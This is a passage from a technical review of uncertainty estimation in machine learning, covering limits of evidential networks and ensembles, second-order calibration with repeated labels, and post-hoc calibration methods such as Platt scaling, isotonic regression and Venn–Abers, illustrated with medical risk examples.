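| Zero–one loss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 40% |

The epistemic share therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on the ensemble. Every row is also calculated as if the ensemble's distribution were right. If the patient's true risk were 0.95, outside the range of the three members' predictions, the table would be the same.

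### Why no loss rewards an honest spread

Ordinary training uses proper scores to teach a network to predict good probabilities. Evidential deep learning is an attempt to extend this to a whole distribution Q over those probabilities, using a loss that compares Q with the observed label y.

One such loss scores only the mean of Q. Beta(3, 7) and Beta(300, 700) have the same mean, so they get the same loss whatever the outcome, and training cannot distinguish between them. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that many Dirichlet distributions always fit equally well under a loss of this kind. They trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 cases from different random starting weights, and the fitted values of a and b varied widely from run to run.

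Another option is to score every possible risk p separately and average the scores over Q. With the Brier score, this gives

E[(p − y)²] = (m − y)² + Var(p),

where m is the mean of Q. The variance of p only ever adds to the loss, so the best Q has no spread at all. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that this happens with every convex score, including log loss. In their example of a coin of unknown bias, the loss is lowest when Q puts all its weight on the observed share of heads, whether that share comes from ten tosses or from a million.

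These two failures might only mean that nobody has yet found the right loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) therefore asked whether any loss could work. The heart of the matter, for a yes-or-no outcome, is a short calculation. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting a distribution R when the label turns out to be y. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is p·L(R, 1) + (1 − p)·L(R, 0). Someone whose actual belief about p is the distribution Q has to average this over Q, which gives

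m·L(R, 1) + (1 − m)·L(R, 0).

The expected loss depends on the belief Q only through its mean m. The correct distributions for the ambiguous and the mixed group both have a mean of 0.5, so every report R has the same expected loss for both groups. Any report that is best for one group is therefore also best for the other. A strictly proper loss would need a different best report for each group, so no such loss exists. This holds for any kind of network and any amount of data.

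A loss can be proper without being strictly proper. The Brier score of the mean is an example, but only because it ignores the spread. A theorem in the January 2023 preprint by Bengs and colleagues would imply that this score is not proper, but the score meets the theorem's conditions and is proper, so the theorem cannot be right as printed. The conclusion about strictly proper losses does not depend on this theorem.

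Single labels can teach a model probabilities but not the spread of those probabilities. Labels from similar patients can be averaged into a frequency, which can be compared with the predicted probability. To learn a spread in the same way, the model would need a sample of true probabilities, which nobody observes.

### How a setting determines the spread

Developers of evidential networks keep the distribution from collapsing to a point by adding a penalty to the averaged loss. A common version is

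E[−log p(y)] + λ · KL(Q ‖ Q₀),

where p(y) is the probability that p gives to the observed label and Q₀ is a reference distribution, normally the flat one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from Q₀, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived exactly what a sufficiently flexible network learns from this loss with unlimited data. A patient with true risk p gets the distribution

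Beta(1 + p/λ, 1 + (1 − p)/λ).

The number of training cases does not appear in it. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, the results are as follows.

| λ | Distribution with unlimited data | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.3, 1.7) | 43% | 25 points |
| 0.1 | Beta(4, 8) | 33% | 13 points |
| 0.01 | Beta(31, 71) | 30% | 4.5 points |

Beta(4, 8) is also what a Bayesian with a flat prior would believe after seeing ten similar patients, three of whom had the event. So a network trained on millions of patients outputs the uncertainty that a Bayesian would have after seeing only ten if λ = 0.1, or a hundred if λ = 0.01. As Bengs and colleagues (2022) explain, a Bayesian analysis has one prior for the whole data set, and its influence fades as the data accumulate. The evidential loss applies its penalty to every training case, so adding data does not weaken the penalty's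 influence.

Shen and colleagues confirmed this on image data. As they enlarged the training set, accuracy rose but the epistemic estimates stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimates changed with λ, although λ is a developer's setting and can't affect how random the outcomes are. They also corrected an error in Bengs and colleagues (2022), who had claimed that the method fails both when λ is too large and when it is too small. Both proofs took the entropy of a point mass to be 0, when it is minus infinity. With this corrected, the claim about small values no longer holds, but the claim about large values becomes stronger, because some uncertainty remains for every λ above zero, however much data there is.

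Jürgens and colleagues judged the spread from evidential networks by how closely it matched the variation in an ordinary network's predictions when it is retrained on new data. They measured that variation in a simulation, drawing 100 training sets from a known process with one input and training a network on each. The evidential spread was close to zero without a penalty. Adding one widened it, but no value of λ they tried brought it close to the variation across the retrained networks, and the mismatch was especially large for inputs outside the range of the training data. They describe λ as fixing an "uncertainty budget" that the network divides among the training cases.

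This standard is open to dispute because it depends on the choice of network and training method, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the one true epistemic uncertainty. But the formula from Shen and colleagues does not rely on it. If a hospital used an evidential network's spread as an interval for a patient's risk, a developer would largely have chosen the interval's width in advance.

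### What disagreement between models misses

Ensembles don't have this problem, because their spread comes from actual differences between trained models. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that this spread is still wrong in two ways.

The variance split can miss bias, an error that all the models share. Suppose a patient has a true risk of 90%, but three models lack some important feature of the disease and give risks of 28%, 30% and 32%. Because the models agree closely, the split attributes nearly all the uncertainty to chance, with an aleatoric part of 0.21 and an epistemic part of 0.0003. But the mean prediction is off by 60 percentage points, and the correct aleatoric variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

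Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a deep ensemble that predicted a number instead of a yes-or-no outcome. The true curve oscillated rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and was smooth on the right, with a lot of noise. On the left, the networks all missed the oscillations in much the same way, so the ensemble's estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were high and its estimates of epistemic uncertainty were low, the reverse of the truth. Regularisation, which keeps networks from fitting noise, makes some bias of this kind unavoidable with limited data.

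The other fault is that each method captures only some of the reasons why predictions vary. Suppose that a model built on one year's patients gives somebody a risk of 28% or 32%, depending on the random seed, while a model built on the next year's gives 48% or 52%. A deep ensemble trained on the first year has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and nothing in it hints at the 20-point gap between the years. By the law of total variance,

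total variance = average variance between seeds + variance between data sets,

and a deep ensemble estimates only the first term. Jiménez and colleagues measured both terms by training networks on 20 simulated data sets with ten seeds each. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks underestimated the combined variance. Bootstrap ensembles should do better because they vary the data, but they can only reuse cases already in the data set, and in these experiments they underestimated it too.

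Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. This advice is sensible for ensembles but does not apply to evidential networks, whose spread can be far too wide when data are plentiful, as the table for λ shows. Their examples all involve predicting numbers, although the bias argument applies equally to predicted risks. They add that in practice the two estimates often rise and fall together, which is another reason to doubt that either measures what its name suggests.

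### The defence of second-order methods

Shen and colleagues think the impossibility result is narrower than it seems, because it covers only losses that compare a distribution with a label. A developer can instead train an ensemble and then train a single network to reproduce the distribution of the ensemble's predictions, a method called distillation. The loss now compares one distribution with another, so the theorem doesn't apply. Shen and colleagues did this with models trained on different random subsets of the data. The resulting network's epistemic uncertainty shrank as the data grew, and it detected unfamiliar images better than standard evidential networks did, though the method requires training the ensemble as well. Distillation removes the arbitrary influence of λ, but the network still inherits any bias that the ensemble's members share.

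Another defence is that many uses need only a ranking. Jürgens and colleagues accept that evidential networks do well at detecting inputs unlike the training data, because this task requires only that unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. A clinic that sends its most uncertain 5% of scans to a senior radiologist also needs only a ranking. But if the clinic tells a patient that the risk is between 20% and 40%, the width of that interval has to be right.

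Hofman and colleagues (2025) also defend second-order distributions, but argue that no single measure of uncertainty should be expected to suit every task. They recommend choosing the scoring rule to match the use. They prove that if a model may decline to predict some cases, and users judge it by its loss on the rest, it should decline where total uncertainty is highest, as measured by the users' scoring rule. The matching rule did best in an experiment with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. For detecting unfamiliar images, the entropy version of epistemic uncertainty was best. An ensemble trained on one collection of photographs used it to distinguish those from another collection with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.76 for the zero–one version. The zero–one version did best for choosing which unlabelled images to have labelled next, including medical images.

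Hüllermeier co-wrote both this paper and the impossibility results. The two are consistent because Hofman and colleagues take the second-order distribution as given, from a Bayesian approximation or an ensemble, and study how best to summarise it, and a better summary cannot correct a wrong distribution. For risk prediction, the choice of summary also matters less than their experiments suggest, because with only two possible outcomes all three versions of total uncertainty rank patients in the same order.

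### What the theorems leave open

None of these results rules out Bayesian inference, which derives the spread from a prior and a model instead of from a loss on single labels. Bengs and colleagues conclude that second-order learning has to be Bayesian, and that the prior will influence how much uncertainty results.

Suppose a model assumes, correctly, that all patients in a group share one unknown risk. With a flat prior and 30 events among 100 patients, the posterior is Beta(31, 71), with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. With 3,000 events among 10,000 patients, the standard deviation falls to 0.46 points. One label per patient is enough here because, under this assumption, labels from different patients are repeated observations of the same probability.

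If the assumption is wrong, the same calculation gives a precise but wrong answer. Suppose half of the patients have a risk of 0% and the other half a risk of 60%, and the recorded inputs don't distinguish them. About 3,000 of the 10,000 still have the event, and the posterior is just as narrow around 30%, a risk that none of the patients has. Single labels cannot reveal the mistake, because a group in which everyone has a 30% risk would produce the same data.

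Richer data can reveal the spread of p. If two doctors independently label each scan, the chance that both call for a cast is the mean of p², as with two tosses of the same coin. This depends on the spread of p as well as its mean.

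## Checking second-order uncertainty with repeated labels

### Two labels per scan

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 scans a 50% probability of needing a cast, and two doctors judge every scan independently, writing 1 for a cast and 0 for none. In the ambiguous group, each doctor is equally likely to write 1 or 0, whatever the other writes. In the mixed group, the doctors always agree. The expected counts are below, where p is again the true probability for a scan.

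| Scans with a 50% prediction | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Mean of p² | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous group | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mixed group | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half at 0.3, half at 0.7 | 290 | 210 | 210 | 290 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Anyone with the labels can calculate the last two columns. The product of a scan's two labels is 1 only for the pair 11, so the average product is the share of 11 pairs, which estimates the mean of p². Subtracting the square of the average label, 0.5² = 0.25, leaves the variance of p, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Two doctors label a scan differently with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate estimates the aleatoric part, the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.25, 0 and 0.21 for the three groups.

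With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.008, so a true value of 0.04 is easy to distinguish from zero. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 0.025, and an estimate of 0.04 could be due to chance.

### Training a model on pairs

Johnson and colleagues built a training method on this calculation. Their model predicts the probabilities of the four possible pairs of labels instead of the probability of one label, and training minimises log loss on the observed pairs. They call a model second-order calibrated if its predicted mean and variance equal the mean and variance of the true probabilities among the cases it groups together. They prove this is equivalent to ordinary calibration in predicting pairs. The theorem that no loss on single labels can reward an honest spread does not apply here, because log loss on pairs rewards accurate pair probabilities,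 and these determine the spread.

Johnson and colleagues explain the method with a student who copies. A student who knows the answer gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's paper, while one who doesn't know can improve a guess by looking. In the same way, a model that knows a scan's true probability gains nothing from seeing the first doctor's label before it predicts the second. The variance of p is

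P(first = 1) · [P(second = 1 | first = 1) − P(first = 1)].

For the mixed group this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, because the first label determines the second. For the ambiguous group it is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. When half the scans have a probability of 0.3 and half have 0.7, a first label of 1 raises the probability that the second is also 1 from 50% to 58%, which gives 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04.

They compared the method with others on simulated data, where the true probability changed slowly with the input in some places and rapidly in others. An ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model of smooth curves) gave confident but wrong predictions where the changes were rapid. An evidential network gave high uncertainty estimates in a region where it fitted well. The variance from the pair model matched the actual squared error even where the model fitted badly. This holds only if the pair predictions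 are calibrated, which can be checked on held-out pairs.

### Matching the whole distribution

Two labels per case determine only the mean and variance of the true probabilities, and quite different groups can share both. For example, the group with half its scans at 0.3 and half at 0.7 has the same mean (0.5) and variance (0.04) as a group with 84% of its scans at 0.5, 8% at 0 and 8% at 1, so both produce the same mix of label pairs. But in the second group, about one scan in six has a clear answer that the model has missed. Three labels per scan would not separate these groups either, because both are symmetric around 0.5. Four would, but it would take several thousand scans to detect the difference, because all four doctors would agree on 24.8% of the scans in the first group and 26.5% in the second.

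Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define a series of requirements. A model that returns a second-order distribution is higher-order calibrated if, among all the cases given a particular distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Nobody can check this directly, because the true probabilities are unobservable. A version that can be checked is kth-order calibration, which requires the model's distribution to predict correctly how often each combination of k independent labels occurs. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is the version that Johnson and colleagues studied.

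A kth-order calibrated model gets the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ right. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, as k increases, such a model approaches full higher-order calibration at a rate of 1/√k. For a yes-or-no outcome, the distance between the stated and true distributions is at most 1/(2√k) on the probability scale. This bound is 5 percentage points with 100 labels per case, but about 35 points with two, which is too loose to be useful.

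Higher-order calibration makes the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty correct. If a model has it, then

average of G(p) over the stated distribution = average of G(p) over the true probabilities in the group,

where G is the chosen measure of aleatoric uncertainty, such as p(1 − p) or entropy. The epistemic estimate is then also correct, and equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from their mean. For the Brier score, this is the variance of p. The theorem needs no assumption about the data or about the form of the model, unlike the usual guarantees for Bayesian methods. But it concerns averages over all the cases with the same prediction, so it doesn't give the aleatoric uncertainty of any single scan.

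Two labels are enough for the Brier version because p(1 − p) = p − p², so its average depends only on the averages of p and p². Entropy contains a logarithm, and no finite number of averages of powers of p determines its average exactly. Ahdritz and colleagues approximate entropy with polynomials, and in their proof the number of labels needed per case for an error of ε grows like (1/ε)^1.39. At that rate, halving the error takes about 2.6 times as many labels.

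We can also use the same averages to compute intervals for the true probabilities. If all we know is that the patients given a certain prediction have an average risk of 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an interval guaranteed to contain the true risks of at least 95% of them has to extend 22 points either way, from 8% to 52%. With four labels per patient we would also know the fourth moment, and for a bell-shaped distribution the interval would shrink to about 14 points either way. Both intervals are wider than the usual two standard deviations either way because they hold for any distribution with those moments.

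### Photographs with fifty labels

A developer can add higher-order calibration to an existing model. In the procedure of Ahdritz and colleagues, the developer first groups cases with similar predictions, such as all scans between 60% and 65%. Several labellers then judge each case in a sample from each group. The share of labellers who said "cast" is a rough estimate of that case's true probability, and these shares together form the group's second-order distribution. By the researchers' formula, about 1,000 pairs of labels per group are enough to bring the stated distribution of pairs within 5 percentage points of the true one, on average, with 95% confidence. A model with 20 groups would need about 20,000 pairs.

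They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as trucks and deer, with at least 50 human labels for each photograph. The network was trained on 45,000 other photographs with one label each. They used half of CIFAR-10H to calibrate the network and the other half to test it. In both halves, they used all of a photograph's labels to approximate its true class probabilities. The error is the average gap between a group's estimated and actual aleatoric uncertainty, both measured as entropy.

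| Method | Error in aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Calibrated with 1 label per photograph | 0.501 |
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.308 |
| Epinet (a network with an added random input) | 0.307 |
| Calibrated with 2 labels | 0.307 |
| Calibrated with 5 labels | 0.158 |
| Calibrated with 10 labels | 0.088 |
| Calibrated with 50 labels | 0.026 |

Calibration left accuracy at about 91%, so it improved only the uncertainty estimates. Using two labels did no better than an ensemble that used only one, partly because of how the procedure estimates entropy. A pair of labels gives a share of 0, ½ or 1, which makes the labellers look more certain than they are. For p(1 − p), shares from pairs give exactly half the correct value on average, which doubling corrects, but entropy has no such exact correction.

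The absolute sizes of these errors are hard to interpret. Ahdritz and colleagues put the average true aleatoric uncertainty at 0.17, so a method that estimated zero for every photograph would have an error of only 0.17. The steady fall in error with more labels is better evidence than any single value.

They found the same trend on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each labeled with an emotion by ten people. The error fell from 0.615 with one label to 0.349 with two, 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten. Training a network directly on sets of labels gave a higher error, 0.355 with four labels, but the two methods grouped the photographs differently, so the comparison is not exact. The ten-label result also looks better than it should, because ten labels were used to define the ground truth.

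The calibrated CIFAR-10H model's uncertainty estimates also suggested where a better model could help. The photographs with the largest epistemic share mostly showed objects at odd angles or closely cropped, which people had no trouble naming. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mainly blurred or otherwise ambiguous, and the labellers had disagreed about them.

### Measuring and correcting a stated spread

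Many models return a mean m and a variance σ² instead of a full distribution. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek and colleagues define a second-order calibration error for them:

CE₂ = E|η₁ − m| + E|η₂ − (m² + σ²)|.

Here η₁ is the event rate among cases with the same m and σ², and η₂ is the mean of p² among them, estimated from the products of label pairs. If a model gives the scans in the mixed group a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, the mean is correct, so its term is zero. The other term is |0.5 − 0.29| = 0.21, the difference between the true variance of 0.25 and the stated variance of 0.04.

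Few cases share exactly the same m and σ². Ahdritz and colleagues therefore group similar predictions. Ciosek and colleagues instead add noise to m and σ², as they do for ordinary calibration, fit one polynomial to the first labels and another to the products, and insert the fitted values into the formula. For n pairs, the error of their estimate is within a factor of (log n)^1.5 of the optimal 1/√n rate, and it is not known whether that factor can be avoided. The advantage of their method is that nobody has to choose the groups. It is not faster in general, because a fixed set of groups also allows a rate of 1/√n.

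CE₂ is an average over all cases, so it can be low even when the spread is badly wrong for a small group of patients. Ahdritz and colleagues require the spread to be approximately right in every group. When both measures average over the same groups, they agree to within a small constant factor.

The fitted functions can also correct the model's mean and variance. Ordinary Platt scaling fits a curve that converts a model's probabilities into better calibrated ones. Second-order Platt scaling replaces m with η₁ and σ² with η₂ − η₁². Suppose a model gives some scans a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.04, but doctors say "cast" 45% of the time, and both doctors say it for 30% of the scans. The corrected mean is 0.45 and the corrected variance is 0.30 − 0.45² ≈ 0.10. The correction works for ensembles, Bayesian models and evidential networks because it uses only the model's mean and variance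 and the label pairs.

Ciosek and colleagues ran three experiments on simulated data. In one, the estimation error fell in proportion to about n^(−0.7) as they increased the number of pairs, n, to 50,000, which is faster than for grouping or local averaging. In another, they trained an ensemble of 20 networks on only 24 cases, and the correlation between its stated variance and the true variance was just 0.10. Correction with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced CE₂ from 0.37 to 0.04. A clinic with 20,000 pairs of labels would not train on only 24 cases, so this result shows that the correction works but not how much it would improve a sensibly trained model.

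Their third simulation tests whether the size of the variance matters once the ranking is right. A clinic can refer patients with a predicted risk between 35% and 65% to a panel of specialists. For a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, the expected gain from referral is 2σ² − 0.06, where σ² is the variance and 0.06 is the cost of a referral. Some of these patients have a true risk near 50%, so the panel adds nothing. Others belong to one of two hidden subtypes with risks of about 12% and 88%, and for them the true variance is about 0.145 and the gain about 0.23. The model ranks the two kinds of patients correctly but gives the hidden subtypes a variance of only about 0.06, which implies a gain of about 0.06. A clinic that requires a gain of 0.10 for a referral would therefore refer almost none of them. After second-order Platt scaling, the clinic's decisions were nearly as good as if it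 had known the true risks.

The fourth experiment used real labels from 300 items about the weather, each judged for sentiment by 20 crowd workers. The task was to find the items on which two new workers would disagree. When only 5% of the items could be inspected, second-order Platt scaling found 46.4 disagreements per 100 inspected, compared with 30.9 for the best method that corrected only the mean and 49.8 for perfect knowledge. However, Ciosek and colleagues used artificial model scores, constructed so that the two numbers together identified the ambiguous items but neither did so alone. The result therefore shows that the correction can use such information, but not that a real model's variance contains it.

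### What one label per case can check

Hoarau proposes a test that needs no repeated labels. A model is "epistemically calibrated" if, among cases given the same second-order distribution, the event rate equals the mean of that distribution. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model gives half its patients a narrow distribution with a mean of 30% and the other half a wide one with the same mean. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second have the event, the model is calibrated in the ordinary sense because the overall rate is 30%, but it is not epistemically calibrated because the rate is not 30% in each group.

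Hoarau also states the condition in terms of the spread. Let φ be a probability drawn from the model's distribution. The condition is then that the average of (r − φ)² equals the distribution's variance, which sounds like a check on whether the variance is right. But φ averages to m, so

E[(r − φ)²] = (r − m)² + Var(φ).

The variance appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, leaving (r − m)² = 0, which holds exactly when the mean is right. Hoarau's proof that the two statements are equivalent uses the same expansion.

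The test therefore cannot show whether the stated spread matches the real variation in risk. A model passes if it gives every scan in the mixed group a probability of exactly 0.5, with no spread. A model also passes if it gives every scan in the ambiguous group a distribution with half its weight on 0 and half on 1. Both models' epistemic uncertainty is as wrong as it can be. In Ciosek and colleagues' terms, epistemic calibration covers the η₁ part of the error, but covering the η₂ part requires repeated labels.

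Hoarau turns the condition into an error measure, the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE), by grouping cases on which all the ensemble's members make similar predictions. He compared nine methods on two sets of images, each divided into ten yes-or-no tasks such as "truck or not". On handwritten digits, the Bayesian and ensemble methods mostly had an EECE of 0.00, while random forests had 0.01 to 0.02. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, Monte Carlo dropout and a similar method called DropConnect scored 0.00 to 0.01, and random forests scored 0.03 to 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression scored 0.00 on nine tasks and 0.24 on trucks.

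With ideal groups, EECE is the average of (r − m)², so these results are mostly further evidence about calibration of the mean. The random forests' scores may be partly due to the grouping. Averaging each tree's predictions over a group removes some of the differences between trees, but the variance in the formula still includes them, so the two sides can differ even when the mean is right.

Still, the test is useful in medicine because it works with outcomes that happen once. A hospital can check whether patients with a predicted risk of 30% and a wide interval have the event as often as patients with the same predicted risk and a narrow interval. If they don't, the predictions are wrong in a way that a calibration plot would not show.

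### Opinions and outcomes

Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a health outcome occurs only once per patient. If the label is whether a patient dies within a year, nobody can repeat the year to get a second label. They regard this limit as inherent in the problem.

There is a partial exception, because p(y=1|x) is defined by the recorded inputs and not by the person. Two patients with the same inputs provide two independent labels for the same x, and there may be many such pairs if the model uses only a few yes-or-no inputs. Even one continuous measurement makes exact matches rare, and treating near matches as exact requires assuming how quickly the risk changes with x.

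Doctors' opinions are easier to repeat, but they record what doctors think rather than whether a bone is broken. In the X-ray example, Ahdritz and colleagues define the true probability of a scan as the share of all doctors who would call for a cast. If every doctor overlooks the same kind of hairline fracture, all the label pairs for those scans are 00. A model that predicts 0% with no spread is then perfectly second-order calibrated on them, even though the patients have broken bones.

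The calculation also fails if the labels are not independent. Suppose the second doctor reads the first one's report and adopts its conclusion for 40% of the scans. In the ambiguous group, the share of 11 pairs rises from 25% to 35%, and the estimated variance of p becomes 0.10 when it should be 0. The model then appears to be missing something a better model could learn, but the increase comes only from copying. The opposite error occurs if a hospital has just two radiologists, one strict and one lenient, who disagree about every ambiguous scan. No 11 pairs occur, and the estimated variance is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which is impossible for a variance. Drawing the doctors at random from a large pool and keeping them from seeing each other's answers avoids both problems, but costs more than using the second readings a hospital already has.

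Repeated labels are most practical when the model predicts a judgement, such as the emotion in a photograph or the grade of an image that several specialists can read separately. They are also easy to collect when a small model is trained to imitate a large one, because the large model can label the same case many times, but those labels can only be used to check how well the small model predicts the large model's output.

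Even repeated expert labels do not help much with a model like ADNEX. Several pathologists can examine the same ovarian tumour after surgery, and their disagreements measure how reliable the diagnosis is. But the risk before surgery is how often women with the same measurements have a malignant tumour, and each woman still provides only one outcome.

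## Calibration methods and the experiments that compare them

One outcome per patient is enough to correct predictions so that they match the true probabilities on average, but not to show how widely those probabilities vary. Most calibration methods are post-hoc, meaning the developer leaves the trained model unchanged and fits a correction function g to predictions and outcomes from a separate calibration set. For a new patient, g(p) then replaces the model's prediction p. Because g uses only the prediction, it works with any model. But it also gives patients with the same prediction the same correction, so it cannot separate the two halves of the mixed group of X-rays.

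### Corrections with a formula

John Platt proposed Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. It passes the score through an S-shaped curve. For a model that already returns probabilities, the natural version is

g(p) = σ(α · logit(p) + β),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds back into a probability. The developer chooses the α and β that minimise log loss on the calibration set. This is the same regression that measures the calibration slope and intercept, now used as a correction.

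Platt scaling needs little data because it estimates only two numbers, an intercept and a slope. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without for measuring an intercept and slope, which is a sensible minimum here too. The method fails when an intercept and slope can't correct the errors, for example when low risks are right and high risks are too high.

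Platt scaling can also fail because of how software implements it. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the popular package scikit-learn fits σ(αp + β), using the predicted probability p instead of its log-odds. With log-odds, setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves an already calibrated model's predictions unchanged, but no values of α and β do this in scikit-learn's version. If a perfectly calibrated model's predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, scikit-learn's best-fitting curve would change a prediction of 1% to about 7%.

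Temperature scaling estimates a single number, the temperature T:

g(p) = σ(logit(p)/T).

A temperature above 1 moves predictions towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. With T = 2, which corrects a calibration slope of 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%. A prediction of 50% never changes, so temperature scaling cannot correct a model whose predicted risks are too low throughout, such as ADNEX.

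Temperature scaling is more popular for problems with many classes. It divides the logarithm of every class's probability by a constant T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the most probable class stays the same. Vector scaling gives each of the K classes its own multiplier and shift. Matrix scaling lets every class's correction depend on all the other classes, which takes K(K + 1) numbers, or 110 for ten classes and about a million for a thousand. Without regularization, it overfits the calibration set. Dirichlet calibration uses the same formula with a penalty on large corrections, and structured matrix scaling sets the strength of its penalties from the number of cases and classes. A developer can also calibrate each class separately against all the others and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

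Beta calibration has three numbers and is meant for yes-or-no outcomes:

g(p) = σ(a · ln p − b · ln(1 − p) + c).

If a = b, this is Platt scaling on the log-odds. Otherwise it can adjust low and high predictions differently, because ln p changes most at low predictions and ln(1 − p) at high ones. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a prediction of 90% falls to 74%, while one of 10% falls only to 9.5%. Quadratic scaling gets similar flexibility by adding a squared term to Platt's formula. Both methods fit a single smooth curve, so they cannot correct errors that change direction several times.

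### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the calibration cases by score and starts with each case's label as its estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two and replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the estimates never fall. For six cases with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, one pooling step gives the final estimates 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.

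Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. It can correct any error that preserves the ranking of the predictions, but it needs more data than fitting a formula does. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, cite a result showing that its squared calibration error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). At that rate, halving the typical error takes eight times as many cases, compared with about four times as many for a formula of the right shape.

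With few cases, the first and last steps are often exactly 0 or 1. In the example, anyone with a score of 0.8 or more gets a risk of 100% based on two patients. If a new patient with such a score does not have the event, log loss is infinite. Each step also gives the same risk to patients whom the model ranked differently, which can lower the AUROC slightly. Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, add that the method tends to overfit if the developer reuses the model's training cases for calibration.

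### Two fits for every patient

Vovk and Petej introduced the Venn–Abers method in that paper. ("Abers" comes from the initials of the five statisticians who published the pooling algorithm in 1955.) The method tests how sensitive the isotonic estimate is by adding the new patient to the calibration data twice, once with the label 0 and once with the label 1, and running isotonic regression each time. Suppose we add a new patient with a score of 0.5 to the six above.

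| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 (new) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, assuming 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic fit | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels, assuming 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic fit | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The Venn–Abers interval runs from p₀ = 1/3 to p₁ = 2/3. If a user needs a single probability, the usual formula is

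p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) = (2/3)/(1 − 1/3 + 2/3) = 0.5.

This p gives the same extra log loss whichever label occurs, compared with reporting p₁ for an event or p₀ for a non-event. It also avoids predictions of complete certainty. For a new case with a score of 0.95, plain isotonic regression gives 100%, while Venn–Abers gives an interval from 2/3 to 1 and a merged value of 75%.

In the original version, the developer has to retrain the model twice for every new patient. The version that is now common needs less computation, because it trains the model once, sets some cases aside for calibration and repeats only the isotonic fits. Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd (2023) use this version in *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers*, applying it to 10,000 records of machines, 339 of which had failed. A random forest's ECE was only 0.007 over all the records, but 0.147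 among the machines it predicted would fail, because it gave them probabilities that were too low. Venn–Abers reduced the ECE for those machines to 0.026, about as well as isotonic regression did. For one machine, the forest's probability was 46% and the Venn–Abers interval ran from 41% to 70%.

### What the Venn–Abers guarantee promises

Vovk and Petej prove a guarantee that holds for any number of calibration cases, provided all the cases, including the new one, come independently from the same population. Let Y be the new patient's true label, and let P_Y be the matching member of the pair, which is p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it does not. Then

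P(Y = 1 | P_Y) = P_Y.

So the member of the pair that matches the true label is perfectly calibrated. In the example, suppose the new patient does have the event. Then all seven labels in the fit that assumed 1 are correct, and its middle block has the labels 1, 1 and 0. Someone who saw these seven cases without knowing which was new would think each of the three cases in the block equally likely to be the new one. If the new case is in that block, its chance of an event is therefore 2/3, which is the value of the fit.

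Many descriptions of the method overstate its guarantee. The interval can miss the true probability, although Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) write in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* that it is "guaranteed to contain the true probability". Suppose a model gives every scan in the mixed group the same score, and 500 of 1,000 calibration scans need a cast. Isotonic regression puts all the scans in one block, so the interval for a new scan runs from 500/1,001 to 501/1,001 (49.95% to 50.05%). The true probability is 0 for half of the scans and 1 for the rest, so the interval contains it for none of them.

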